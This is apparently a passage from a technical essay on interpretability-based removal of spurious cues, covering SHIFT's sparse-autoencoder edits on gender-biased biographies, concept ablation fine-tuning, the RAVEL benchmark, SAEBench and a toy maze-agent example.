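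The keyword method compares each biography's activation with the activations for 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those 20 similarities. It also relies on a person who knows what the task is about. For the second-to-last row, the researchers used the balanced set to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. SHIFT matched that row's profession accuracy. The row's worst-group accuracy of 62.9%, which is much lower than SHIFT's, is probably an error, because given the row's other two figures, no group could have scored below 68.4%.

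The researchers could not run SHIFT on individual neurons because they couldn't tell what the neurons meant. When machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of features and neurons that mattered for this task on a scale from 0 to 100, the features averaged 81.5 and the neurons 36.0.

### Retraining on the same biased data

More training on biased biographies helped, and the two-number maze network shows why it can. Suppose the network puts a weight of 0.7 on the cheese and 0.3 on the corner, and a researcher sets the corner's number, b, to zero. The output in a training maze is now 0.7·t when it should be t. Training on the same mazes corrects this by raising the weight on the cheese to 1, because only one cue is left and the training data are no longer ambiguous.

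Concept ablation fine-tuning, the 2025 method from Casademunt and colleagues, applies the same idea earlier, so that the model has to fit its training data without the unwanted directions from the start of fine-tuning. For a single direction v of length 1, this means replacing each activation h with

h − (h·v)v.

In the small network, removing the corner's number throughout training again leaves a weight of 1 on the cheese. But if a researcher confused the two numbers and removed the cheese's instead, training would produce an agent that follows only the corner and still scores perfectly on every training maze.

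*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) includes a useful control for methods of this kind. The study fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, with some autoencoder features blocked. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse, so the gain depended on which features were blocked.

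Retraining can also backfire if other unwanted cues remain. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied linear models with too few examples to determine every weight. In one case, a real cue and two spurious ones all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each cue. Removing one spurious cue raises the other two weights to 1, so the model relies more on the remaining spurious cue. Khani and Liang also found this pattern in a network that judged from photographs whether celebrities were wearing lipstick. Removing hair colour as a cue made the network more sensitive to earrings.

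This could have happened with SHIFT, because any trace of gender that the edit missed would have helped the retrained probe classify the biased biographies. Only the balanced set could show whether the probe used such traces. Gender accuracy there fell from 54.0% to 52.0%, so the probe doesn't seem to have used them much.

Khani and Liang also proved that if the target stays exactly proportional to the spurious cue in the test data, removing the cue never reduces a linear model's error. An edit like SHIFT improves accuracy only if some later examples contain one cue without the other.

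### Where the separating information came from

In the biased biographies, a feature for women and a feature for nurses predict the same label equally well. The researchers could tell them apart because the autoencoders were trained on The Pile, where many women are not nurses. That training favored separate features for the two, and the researchers could see what each feature responded to from the passages that activated it.

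The other source was the researchers' own judgement. They knew the task was to identify professions and that "née" has nothing to do with being a nurse. Someone who believed the classifier was supposed to detect gender could have run the same procedure on the same features and kept the ones that SHIFT removed.

The biographies may also have been easier to work with than the mazes. The gender and profession labels matched perfectly, but the words that convey gender and profession can vary. One nurse's biography might use "she" in every sentence and refer to nursing once, while another might refer to nursing in every sentence and use "she" once. Activations from the biased set can therefore differ in how strongly they express each cue. Mazes with the cheese always in the corner have no comparable variation.

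Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT needs no *labelled* data in which the cues disagree, but they acknowledge that the inspection step uses extra unlabelled text. Needing no such labelled data is a real advance over most earlier methods for removing unwanted cues, which need at least some labelled examples that separate them. However, Marks and colleagues still used new environments, the Pile to find the features and the balanced set to check the result, so their work doesn't support the stronger claim that editing makes a new environment unnecessary.

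Still, researchers may learn to recognise a cue in one environment and want to predict behaviour in another, which weakens the argument that anyone who can find a cue's representation could have run the decisive test. Before anyone looked at balanced data, inspection had shown that most of the features behind the classifier's answers were irrelevant to profession, and that many only detected gendered names or pronouns. A researcher could have predicted from this that the classifier would do badly on male nurses.

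SHIFT removes a cue, whereas the maze edits move one. Switching off "female" features does not make the model treat the subject as a man, so the experiment does not test what happens when both cues are present and disagree.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests edits that do change a cue. The benchmark covers five kinds of entity, including cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. A typical test gives a language model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the continent with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia", but with the same edit it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

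Two scores capture these requirements. The cause score is the share of patches that change the chosen attribute to the source entity's value. The isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes as they were. The overall score is the average of the two. An overall score of 50% is poor because a patch that replaced everything could score 100% for cause and 0% for isolation, and an edit that did nothing would score close to the reverse.

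The table gives the best overall scores on the language model Llama2-7B, for entities and for prompt wordings that the methods had not seen.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The autoencoder did no better than an edit that changes nothing. With ordinary DAS, patching a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Training DAS to also leave other attributes unchanged improved its results and considerably reduced such side effects.

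It did not separate every pair. Country and language stayed entangled, as did latitude and longitude, and the same pairs were hard to separate for all five methods trained with labels. Correlation can't fully explain this, because latitude and longitude are less closely correlated than country and time zone. Latitude and longitude are, however, both numbers in the same format. Separation also depended on the layer. For a city's country, the isolation score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so an edit at too early a layer can fail even when the model separates the attributes at a later one.

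Edits are easier to check in RAVEL than in a maze experiment. A researcher can ask a language model about a city's continent and language in separate prompts, so it is clear what each answer should be after a patch, even if no French-speaking Asian city exists. The maze agent's only output is its next move, which both cues affect, so the researcher cannot test separately whether an edit left the encoded corner unchanged.

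### Replacing the human judge

Inspecting features by hand is slow, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how closely each feature was related to gender or profession. Its agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It tended to miss related features.

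They also tried a faster version with no judge, which picks the features that matter most to a probe trained to predict gender. This version needs examples that separate the cues, because the gender and profession labels are identical in the biased set, and a gender probe trained there would be the same as a profession probe. The shortcut is reasonable for grading autoencoders, but SHIFT was interesting because it didn't need such examples.

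Both versions report how much of the possible improvement an edit achieves:

score = (accuracy after the edit − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

By this formula, the original SHIFT experiment scored (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 86%, before retraining and about 100% after it.

Later automated results have often been much lower. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) used the same language model and removed 20 gender-related features. For professors and nurses, one large autoencoder scored 4.7%, and their best combination of eight smaller ones scored 6.6%. Every score for the other three pairs of professions was below 5%.

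The comparison with SHIFT isn't controlled. Marks and colleagues removed more features, at many places in the network, and trained their autoencoders on about 20 times as much text. Any of these differences could explain the gap, though Karvonen and colleagues got good results in their 2024 study with a single autoencoder of a newer design. The low scores do show that having labels for the unwanted cue doesn't guarantee that an edit will remove it.

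In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the automated test one of eight standard measures and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders. For most designs, the score got worse as the number of features grew. They suspect that larger autoencoders split one concept across many narrow features, so removing a fixed number leaves more of the concept behind. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together.

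*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) casts doubt on such rankings. Chanin built artificial activations from known features so that he could construct a perfect autoencoder and score it. The spurious-correlation test ranked it below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. When the test removed 50 or more features, better autoencoders tended to score lower. On a real language model, with 500 features removed, scores fell as the autoencoders trained. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the test.

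His criticism applies to using the test to compare autoencoders. It means that a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that an autoencoder has separated two cues. It doesn't invalidate the SHIFT result, which rests on the classifier's accuracy on balanced biographies.

The RAVEL measure was more consistent. In Chanin's five runs on one autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, the overall score averaged 0.706 and hardly varied. A supervised method based on DAS reached 0.87 in *SAEBench*. Both scores are well above the 2024 figures, but the models, entities and method of choosing features differed, so the increase doesn't measure progress on a single task. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features because his artificial activations contain no cities or languages.

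### An agent with no broader training to borrow from

Mini and colleagues trained their agent only on mazes. A researcher who wanted to use SHIFT on such an agent would have to train the autoencoder on mazes too. If the cheese was always in the corner, that training could lead the autoencoder to merge the two cues.

Suppose the network represents the cheese along one direction and the corner along another at right angles to it, and both have the value t in every training maze. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each cue has a total activity of t + t = 2t. One with a single feature pointing midway between the two directions can reproduce the same activations with an activity of √2·t, or about 1.41t. Both have zero error, so the penalty on activity favours the single feature. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that even ordinary correlations between features can break autoencoders that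 have too few features.

A person inspecting the merged feature could label it "cheese" or "corner" with equal justification, and switching it off would remove both cues.

A pretrained model may already represent the cues separately, but training an agent built on it could change those representations. The SHIFT experiment avoided this problem by keeping the language model fixed and training only the probe on top of it.
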